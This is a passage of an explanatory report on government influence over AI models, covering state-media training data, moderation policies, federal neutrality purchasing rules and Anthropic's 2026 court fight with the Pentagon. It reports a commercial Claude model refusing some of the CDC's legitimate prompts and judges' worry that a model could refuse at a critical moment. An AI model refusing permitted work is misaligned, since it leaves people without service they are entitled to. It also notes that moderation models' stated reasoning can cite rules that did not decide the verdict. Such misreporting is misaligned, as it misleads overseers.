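Companies have since replaced several of these models, and real posts are messier than artificial sentences. A detailed policy would probably also narrow the differences. But the results show how an official could change a platform's standard by steering the platform towards a different supplier, without asking for a new rule.

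### What state media does to a model

A government can also influence a model without dealing with its developer or its client. Developers train language models on text from the web, where some governments publish large amounts of their own. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public training dataset with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 1.6 percent of the dataset's Chinese-language documents shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. State media as a whole may make up a larger share of the text in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) puts the figure at 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur.

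Waight and colleagues measured the effect by giving Meta's Llama 2 extra training on several sets of documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news, matched by topic and date, had a weaker effect, so the scripted wording seems to have mattered as well as the subject.

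The evidence about commercial models is less direct, because companies keep their training data secret. Waight and colleagues asked nine people to compare Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, without telling them which was which. The nine judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government in 75.3 percent of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to give more favourable answers about governments that restrict the press when asked in the country's own language. The researchers accept that each result could have another cause, and they think the influence so far has been unintentional.

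Chatbots that search the web may add to the effect. According to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026), AI systems asked questions in a country's language cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of traffic. Governments can also influence models directly. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes bias that a model picks up from its data from restrictions that Chinese regulations require companies to build in. Both the bias and the restrictions may help explain why, in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, models' ratings of political figures varied with where their developers were based and with the language of the question.

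These studies measured answers and citations, not moderation verdicts, and none tested the effect of American agencies' websites. But a moderation model draws on the same kind of training when it decides whether a political claim is false. If a government influenced its verdicts this way, a court would have no threat, request or payment to examine.

### One post under two policies

In early 2020, according to *DeepSeek for healthcare*, Chinese authorities reported that there was no clear evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people. Suppose that someone posts at the time: "My sister is a nurse. Her patients are catching this from each other." A platform with a model like gpt-oss-safeguard is choosing between two policies:

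- *Deferring policy:* Remove any claim about how a disease spreads that the health authority's current guidance, copied below, does not support.
- *Independent policy:* Remove a claim about a disease if strong published evidence contradicts it and believing it could cause serious injury. Leave up first-hand accounts and claims that scientists are still investigating.

If the model follows the text, it should reach these verdicts:

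| Policy | Guidance reports no clear evidence of spread between people | Guidance confirms spread between people |
|---|---|---|
| Deferring | Violation | Safe |
| Independent | Safe | Safe |

Under the deferring policy, the platform first removes an accurate warning and later allows it, even though the post, the model and the platform's rule stay the same. The authority has in effect written part of the policy. During the pandemic, one company came close to this arrangement when it offered to remove claims as soon as the CDC debunked them.

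*Case as Judge* (2026) warns that even minor changes in a policy's wording can alter decisions about the same content. If the deferring policy covered only claims that the guidance *contradicts*, the first verdict would be uncertain, because an authority that reports no clear evidence of something has not denied it. The platform also needs to copy the guidance into the policy and keep it up to date. If the policy only named the authority, the model would have to rely on its training. When OpenAI gave the larger safeguard model thousands of short factual questions without web search, the model answered 14 percent correctly and 82 percent wrongly.

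Deferring to the authority has advantages, because health agencies usually have better information about a disease than a moderator or a language model does, and their guidance gives every reviewer the same answer. Under the independent policy, the model has to judge which evidence is strong, which the developers of CoPE avoided. The model would probably also leave up an invented story about a nurse whose patients all collapsed after a vaccination, because the story looks like a first-hand account. The platform accepts more falsehoods of that kind to avoid silencing people when the authority is slow or wrong.

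In the United States, a user whose post was removed under the deferring policy would have a much better case if officials had used a threat to get the policy adopted than if the agency had only published its guidance. The user would therefore need to know who asked for the policy.

### What an outsider could inspect

Dated versions of the policy would show when the platform added the sentence about guidance. An auditor could then run the old and new versions on the same posts and count the verdicts that changed, or delete one suspicious sentence, as Li and colleagues did. If the platform uses a model that anyone can download, the auditor could do this without the company's help once the texts are available. With an older classifier, the auditor would need both trained models, and the company may not have kept the old one. Written policies thus make a client's influence easier to exert, but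 also easier to trace if the platform discloses them. The versions would not reveal a new threshold, a change of supplier, or who wanted the edit.

To trace a moderation rule to government pressure, an outsider needs a log of officials' requests. If the log shows that an agency asked for a rule on Monday and the company adopted it on Wednesday, a plaintiff has much of the specific link that the Supreme Court found missing in *Murthy*. The log would miss telephone calls and threats made in speeches, and it would have no entry if the company had guessed what officials wanted.

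A platform could also keep the reasoning that its model writes for each verdict as evidence, but OpenAI cautions that this reasoning can include invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy. When Chance and Chang gave models definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory", the models used the vocabulary of those definitions to justify verdicts of both kinds, so a rule cited in the reasoning may not have determined the verdict.

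Records of the labelling could show who the raters were, what instructions they had and whether a government agency settled the doubtful cases. They would contain little about the text the model learned from before the labelling. An auditor who searched that text for government websites would miss most of what Waight and colleagues found, because only 12 percent of the documents that matched Chinese state material came from known government or news sites, and other people had copied the rest.

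Testing from outside requires the least cooperation. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Lost in Content Moderation* describes a method for auditing commercial moderation services without access to their internal workings. But Fasching told the Annenberg School for Communication that Facebook, Instagram and X do not make clear which models they use. An auditor may therefore test a service that the platform does not use.

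Outside tests can also miss narrow changes. If an edit changes the verdict on one post in 100, a random sample of 300 posts has a 95 percent chance of including at least one affected post. If it changes one in 10,000, the chance is about 3 percent, even though a platform with 100 million posts a day would be treating 10,000 of them differently. Auditors can improve the odds by choosing posts on a subject they already suspect. They also need results from before the edit, so they have to start testing before they know anything will change.

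## Federal purchasing rules for AI models, 2025 and 2026

When federal agencies buy a large language model (LLM), it must now meet a standard of truthfulness and political neutrality. Agencies must also ask for some records of the kind that outside auditors usually can't see, such as a model's hidden instructions or the developer's own bias tests. The standard comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market, but had an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. His critics think these purchasing terms will change the private market anyway.

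### What Trump ordered

Trump's main complaint was that developers had built diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) into their models. He cited three unnamed models. One had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in pictures. Another would not generate images celebrating white people's achievements but did so for other races. A third produced an answer saying that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first example matches Google's Gemini, which generated such pictures in February 2024 until Google suspended the feature and apologised.

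The order tells agencies to buy only LLMs developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- *Truth-seeking:* The model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- *Ideological neutrality:* The model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

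Under the last exception, a supplier can be open about a model's ideological judgements by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before a user types anything), specifications or test results. An openly slanted model might therefore qualify. The order leaves this unclear, because the exception covers only the sentence about developers' judgements, and the ban on favouring "dogmas" has no exception.

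Agencies must write both principles into their LLM contracts. A supplier that breaks them gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If it fails and the agency ends the contract, the supplier pays the cost of taking the model out of use.

### What agencies must ask for

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending, 120 days to write guidance. Its director issued the guidance three weeks late, on 11 December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request at least four things from every supplier of an LLM:

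1. a policy on acceptable uses of the model;
2. a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores;
3. guides or tutorials for users;
4. a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Most large developers already publish the first three. An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, for instance if the public will talk to the model. The longer list includes system prompts, the kinds of output that moderation and safety filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any training done abroad. It also includes changes the supplier made to comply with the rules of any non-federal government, including the European Union and American states, so a federal buyer could learn what another government had required of the model. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights, the numbers set during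 training.

Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material" to eligibility and payment, so they can end the contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation. Calling the requirements material can also trigger the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid.

The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork. Agencies need not apply the terms to models they get under a free open-source licence, but should check those models before use. Agencies decide whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI, which could include a moderation classifier bought to screen comments on an agency's website. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget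 office extends it.

Hickok (2026) objected in *Lawfare* that the guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves. A company that chooses its own test questions can avoid the ones its model handles badly. But if officials choose the questions, they also decide what counts as slant, which gives them more influence over the model's answers.

### From the first contract draft to the final one

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use. Its first draft of a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), barred contractors from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in the system's outputs. Unlike the order, it made no exception for judgements that the user had requested or could readily find. The draft also let officials test the system at any time with benchmarks that they did not have to show the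 supplier. A supplier that failed such a test might not know which answers had caused the failure, and so might make its model avoid politics altogether.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warned in its comments, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), that the draft would undermine Trump's own aims for AI. GSA published a softer version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), this version protected trade secrets, capped decommissioning costs and required written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination. It also dropped a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", a phrase that became central to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major objections to the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t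 fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations asked GSA to remove the principles, which they called "ill-defined".

GSA's final AI clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the earlier ban on partisan judgements and most of the references to "unbiased AI principles". A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. GSA issued the clause as a departure from its normal regulations, so the clause still has to go through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment.

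Other departments have written their own terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, has the strictest wording on neutrality.

| Document | Rule on political slant |
|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | No manipulating answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI"; no intentional partisan judgements unless requested or readily accessible |
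| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | The same, without "such as DEI" |
| GSA's first draft, early 2026 | DEI named again; no intentional partisan judgements, with no exception |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint |
| GSA's final clause, October 2026 | No express ban on partisan judgements, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |

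The Energy Department's wording is even-handed, but a supplier could not follow it literally. If an employee asks who won the 2020 presidential election, the model should answer that Joe Biden won, because the clause also requires truth-seeking. But that answer disadvantages the viewpoint of people who believe the election was stolen, and the clause does not state which duty comes first.

A senior Pentagon contracting official issued templates on 20 October 2026 for putting the principles into contracts. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance is mandatory but that buyers may adapt the wording to each purchase. A company can therefore face different definitions of neutrality from different federal customers.

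### What a supplier has to do now

Under GSA's final clause, a supplier must provide documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" if the government asks, even though GSA has cut the list of principles. The supplier has seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. The government may run its own automated tests and may suspend use of the model at any time. If the government ends an order for cause, the supplier's liability for decommissioning is capped at 25 percent of the order's value. A contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

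The Energy Department can demand more under its contract clause, which requires suppliers to test for ideological bias, fix at their own expense any material, systematic bias the department finds, and give advance notice of changes to training data or moderation settings that are likely to affect neutrality. On request, they must also describe the system prompts that materially affect the model. If a supplier does not fix a violation, the department may withhold payment, switch off functions or record the failure in the company's performance history, which other agencies may consult. The clause also binds subcontractors, so a developer can't avoid it by selling through a reseller. It does not yet apply to private operators' contracts to run the department's laboratories.

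None of these documents requires a supplier to change a model it does not sell to the government. The order's terms apply to "the procured LLM", and the Energy Department's clause applies to systems "provided under this Contract". GSA's first draft allowed tests of the system as configured for government users.

Many suppliers sell the government the same underlying model they offer everyone else. The order addresses how developers built the model, and GSA's final clause covers how they "design, train, and configure" it. If a company complies by retraining its only model, the public gets the retrained version too, but the public model stays the same if the company instead uses a system prompt that applies only to government users' sessions.

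### The case for a buyer's freedom to choose

Defenders of the order point out that a buyer may specify what it wants. An agency can require a word processor to work for blind employees, and they argue that it can likewise require a chatbot to answer questions about history without lecturing. No company has to sell to the government, and the order does not restrict what private customers can buy.

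Trump's supporters also argue that an agency speaks through the models it uses. If a citizen asks a benefits chatbot whether a programme is fair, the answer comes from the agency, which may choose its own message. This argument is strong for public-facing chatbots but weaker for a tool that helps staff with research, because its drafts are not the agency's speech until somebody adopts them. By the same reasoning, a later president could require the government's chatbots to explain systemic racism to every user who asks about poverty, which Trump's supporters might not like.

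The argument from hidden defects applies regardless of whose speech the model's output is. Suppose an agency uses a model to summarise 50,000 public comments on a proposed rule, and the model gives less space to one side. The summary would mislead officials whichever side it was, and they could not discover the slant without reading the comments. This is a good reason to demand system prompts and test results, but a weaker reason to ban particular ideas, since a buyer who knows about a slant can correct for it or choose another model.

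### The case against buying as leverage

Lakier reads *NRA v. Vullo* broadly and accordingly regards the order as apparent jawboning. In her view, the government is telling companies that they will lose contracts if their models produce answers it considers biased. In July 2025, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged the large AI companies to resist the order, warning that it gave them a financial reason to keep their public chatbots from upsetting the administration.

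Critics also say that Trump's order uses "neutral" in a partisan sense. It defines DEI in AI to include "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it names no concept favoured by conservatives. Under that definition, a model that explains a wealth gap partly by past housing discrimination could look biased even if it cites good evidence, while one that omits relevant facts by never mentioning discrimination might pass.

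This objection is stronger against the order than against the contracts that now carry it out. The budget office omitted "such as DEI", the Energy Department protects every viewpoint, and GSA dropped most of its language on neutrality. The title of Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, quotes the reaction of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar, who said the changes reflect how "unworkable" the requirement is. Corynne McSherry of EFF was less relieved and worried that "unsolicited ideological content" could become code for any content officials dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still use the new wording to "force the hand of a vendor", though with less room than before.

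The critics' third claim is that suppliers will not maintain two models, so terms for the government's model will reach the public one. Whether this happens depends on what each option costs. Suppose a company earns $50 million a year in profit from federal contracts. A separate government version would cost $5 million a year, while changing the public model would annoy customers and lose the company $1 million. The company should then change the public model. But if a government-only system prompt costing $50,000 would satisfy the contract, it should leave the public model alone. The contracts' value affects whether the company complies at all, but its choice of how to comply depends only on the cost of each option.

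Suppliers can make separate versions. Anthropic announced special Claude models for national security agencies in June 2025, although the rules exempt many of those agencies' systems. Editing a system prompt also takes little work. But the experiments on moderation models showed that a model may not reliably follow an edited instruction, and a supplier whose payment depends on the answers may prefer to retrain the model. The claim is therefore plausible for slant that comes from training, but much weaker for slant that a prompt can remove.

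### Would Grok pass?

Mark Lemley, who had argued alongside Volokh that the First Amendment should generally protect chatbots' output, asked whether the government would also refuse to buy Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. He considered Grok deliberately engineered to give politically charged answers, and argued that if the government would still buy it, the order was designed to discriminate against one viewpoint. Earlier that month, Grok had praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, and the Pentagon had then announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

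The order makes an exception for some disclosed judgements, so a federal purchase of Grok would not by itself prove Lemley's point. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, and a political instruction that users can read might fall within the exception. A fair official would then have to accept a progressive chatbot whose maker had published equally political instructions. Publishing a prompt does not reveal any slant the model picked up in training.

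An agency could run the test with pairs of prompts that differ only in their politics, such as requests for speeches favouring more or less immigration. Suppose that out of 200 pairs, one model gives clearly better help to the progressive side in 40, and Grok does the same for the conservative side in 40. An even-handed buyer would accept both models or reject both, unless they differed in some other relevant way. No agency is known to have published such a comparison, so outsiders can't yet tell how the government would treat the two models.

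### Three possible clauses

Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may define what it pays for but may not control the recipient's other speech. Applying the doctrine to three hypothetical contract terms produces different results.

A contract clause requiring that the model not volunteer opinions on contested political questions is probably lawful because it describes the product. The supplier can still sell the public a more opinionated version, much as the clinics in *Rust v. Sullivan* could discuss abortion in a separate programme. A clause forbidding the model to call racism systemic would be harder to defend. An agency could probably impose that clause on a chatbot that speaks for the agency, but if the model were a research tool for staff, a judge might ask whether the agency was choosing a product or penalising an opinion.

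A contract clause stating that "None of the supplier's models, including those it offers to the public, will volunteer such opinions" is probably unlawful. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the Court struck down a law that barred public broadcasters from airing editorials if they took certain federal grants. A station that got only one percent of its income from those grants could not use the other 99 percent to editorialise, and it had no way to keep the two separate. A clause covering every model would have the same fault. The government could reply that contractors must already follow some rules across the whole company, such as bans on discrimination in hiring. Those rules mainly concern conduct, whereas this clause would control what millions of private users can read. The supplier's case would still depend on courts treating a chatbot's answers as protected speech, or at least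 protecting users' right to receive them. The trial judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* only partly accepted this position.

The term "The supplier will not publicly advocate DEI in AI" is the easiest of the three to strike down. It concerns what the company's people say, not how the delivered model works, so the uncertainty about chatbots does not arise. The agency could lawfully ask for something narrower, such as a promise that the supplier will not make false statements about the model.

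The published terms are all closest to the first clause. An official could still turn a lawful first clause into something like the second by privately telling the supplier that renewal would be easier if it changed its public chatbot too. *Vullo* leaves some doubt about offers of new business, but a threat to suspend an existing contract over opinions in the public chatbot's answers would look much more like coercion. GSA's clause allows suspension at any time, so a supplier could infer that threat without the official mentioning it.

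### Has any public model changed?

No public evidence shows that a company changed its general model because of the order. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published tests of their models' political even-handedness. The timing is consistent with a response to the federal government, but both companies had made even-handedness a goal before Trump signed the order and had ordinary commercial reasons to want customers from both parties.

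The lack of evidence is weak proof that nothing changed, because a company that made its public chatbot blander to protect a contract would have no reason to announce it, and users would see only a different answer. A researcher could get better evidence by asking dated versions of many models the same political questions. If federal suppliers' models shifted after July 2025 and similar models from companies with no federal business did not, the contracts would be a likely cause. The researcher would still have to separate the order's effect from that of other pressure at the time, including the Missouri attorney general's letters to chatbot makers that month.

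## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, 2026

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how a customer may use a model, whereas the neutrality terms in federal contracts concern a model's answers. Although the dispute didn't involve anyone's posts, it matters for moderation because it produced the fullest court rulings so far on what a government customer may do to an AI supplier whose values it rejects. Two federal courts examined much the same events within a month and disagreed about whether the government had punished the company's speech.

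### "Any lawful use"

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own version, Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

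In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, who heads what is now called the Department of War, thought a contractor should have no veto over lawful military operations. In January 2026 he ordered an "any lawful use" term into every AI contract.

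Both men also argued their case in public. Amodei published a long essay that month on the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, called his concerns "understandable" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If he refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

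Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

On 3 March Hegseth made formal findings against Anthropic under two laws.

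| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| Where Anthropic sued | A federal trial court in California | The D.C. Circuit, the only court the law allows |

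Anthropic sued in a California federal court and the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March against Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the § 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than the military's control over its AI suppliers during a war.

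### The prompts that Claude refused

The government's lawyers repeatedly cited an episode at the CDC, the health agency that platforms had consulted about Covid posts. In 2025 the CDC was using the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or disliked the solution.

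The episode shows that a supplier's values can affect a government customer even if the contract never mentions them. Anthropic had trained the commercial model for general use, and a limit that is sensible for the public can hinder specialists. But the CDC's staff could at least see the refusals and complain, which is much harder to do when a model's answers have a hidden slant.

The two restrictions in the contract were only promises by the Pentagon. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on Claude Gov and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do.

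### Lin's test for retaliation

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims, which means that she decided them without a trial because the facts that mattered were not in real dispute. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she applied much the same three-part test that Media Matters had faced in its suit against the FTC:

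1. *Protected speech.* The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin answered that Amodei had joined a public debate about military AI, and cited *NRA v. Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat pressure on business relationships as outside the First Amendment.
2. *Deterrence.* The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary speaker. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars in 2026.
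3. *Motive.* Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Amodei, had also written a four-page memo recommending the designation. In it he gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

The burden then shifted to the government to show that it *would* have done the same without the speech, not just that it *could* have. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic would have created the same risk by refusing silently. Lin gave two main answers. The department had admitted that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract permitted, so signing would not have protected Anthropic. The department had also accepted the same two restrictions for two years, and nobody there had recorded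 a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

The first answer is weaker than it looks, because if the refusal itself had destroyed the department's trust, a late signature might not have restored it, and the public criticism need not have mattered. The second is better, especially because Michael kept negotiating. The day after the designation, he wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

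Lin also examined the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might sabotage an operation by disabling or altering Claude partway through. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and that the model does not change on its own. The government then argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that the department tests each version and decides when to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company.

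Anthropic won on other grounds too. Lin held that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond before acting. She also held that openly insisting on a contract term is nothing like an adversary's covert sabotage. Hegseth had skipped steps that § 3252 requires, such as explaining to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The government conceded that no law authorised his ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. But Lin rejected a claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with claims against several agencies that had done little or nothing.

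Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and to end its contracts lawfully. An article in Lawfare similarly argued that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor".

### A teacher, a rubbish hauler and an AI company

The government has more control over the speech of people who work for it than over everyone else's. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for a letter to a newspaper criticising how the board raised and spent money. The Supreme Court ruled for the teacher, but it told judges to weigh an employee's interest in speaking on public matters against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) extended this test to contractors. A rubbish hauler in Kansas said county commissioners had ended his contract because he criticised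 them, and the Court held that the First Amendment protected him too.

In *Umbehr*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a company that is only bidding for government work has the same protection. Lin cited a Ninth Circuit case that applied the test to a refusal to award contracts, so bidders in the western states have some protection.

Lin held that the balancing test, which would have helped the government, did not apply. The test covers what the government does as a customer or employer, such as ending a contract. Trump had barred Anthropic from every agency, and Hegseth had told private companies to stop dealing with it even on work unrelated to the military. Both had also made a public example of the company, apparently to deter others. Lin saw these actions as uses of sovereign power, and the government's lawyer conceded that the test does not cover actions beyond keeping or ending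 a contract.

Lin then applied the test anyway. Anthropic was discussing the proper limits on the government's use of AI, which is a public matter even when raised in a negotiation. The government therefore had to show that its interests outweighed the company's right to speak. Lin accepted that national security is a weighty interest but found that the measures went far beyond that interest. She also thought officials had acted as if they did not believe in the danger. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national defence, and by April the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos, Anthropic's new model.

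That evidence of inconsistency is not conclusive, since the military might want a powerful tool and still distrust its maker. But distrust over weapons does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude. If the Pentagon had cancelled only its own agreement, the balancing test would have applied and the government would have had a much better chance of winning.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit took this concern much more seriously than Lin had.

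### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under § 4713 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. This left the department unsure that the model would perform "as needed and intended".

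On this account, Anthropic could cause harm without breaking into a running system, because its ordinary training might produce a model that refuses at a critical moment. Katsas described the "constitution" that Anthropic uses in training, written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

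Lin had given the same incidents much less weight. The CDC had not been using Claude Gov. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in the military operation, and Amodei had then told the department that the company had no objection.

Part of the difference is how much the judges deferred to the Secretary. According to Clearinghouse, the majority regarded weighing the risks of a new technology as the Secretary's job. Judges have little basis for predicting how a model will behave in combat, and a wrong prediction could get people killed. But § 4713 also requires a finding that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. If unpredictability and distrust are enough to justify exclusion, an agency could exclude almost any language model whose maker it dislikes.

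Katsas's First Amendment analysis began much like Lin's. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but found "no causal connection" between them. He reasoned that the department had acted only after Anthropic refused a term the department considered essential, and he read Hegseth's post, despite its insults, as a complaint about that refusal. He also rejected the due-process claim because the department had promptly given Anthropic notice, its reasons and a fair chance to respond. Section 4713 allows an agency to delay the notice in an emergency. According to Anthropic's brief (2026), the first notice arrived on 4 March and the formal determination on 19 March.

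Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that § 4713 did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment question.

Critics outside the court also focused on the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points, even though Congress's own statements showed that it had different threats in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk.

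### How far the rulings conflict

The rulings differ partly because the two laws are worded differently. One refers to an "adversary", a term that is hard to apply to a supplier that openly limits its product, while the other refers to a "person", which plainly includes such a supplier. The D.C. Circuit also reviewed only the § 4713 exclusion, while Lin also reviewed Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings. A judge could follow both rulings by letting the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbidding the wider measures.

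The two courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Lin called the § 3252 designation retaliation, but Katsas found no retaliation in the other designation, which Hegseth made on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit drew the department's reasons largely from Michael's memo. Lin found that the § 3252 designation also rested on that memo.

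Both judges based their arguments on the two years before the conflict. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic's campaigning for AI safety could not explain its exclusion, because the company had campaigned since its founding and the department had still given it contracts. Lin reasoned that the two restrictions could not be the explanation, since the department had long accepted them. The arguments share a weakness, because the department began to insist on the broader term at about the same time that Anthropic's resistance became a public dispute.

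Hegseth's ultimatum is the best evidence for Katsas's view. He made the threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by accepting the term. Michael's memo is the best evidence for Lin's view, because he listed criticism among the reasons for the penalty. The Pentagon was probably reacting to both the refusal and the criticism. The refusal alone could well have led it to stop buying Claude, but is a poor explanation for telling defence contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic.

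On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. In the California case, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

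### Refusing, demanding and punishing

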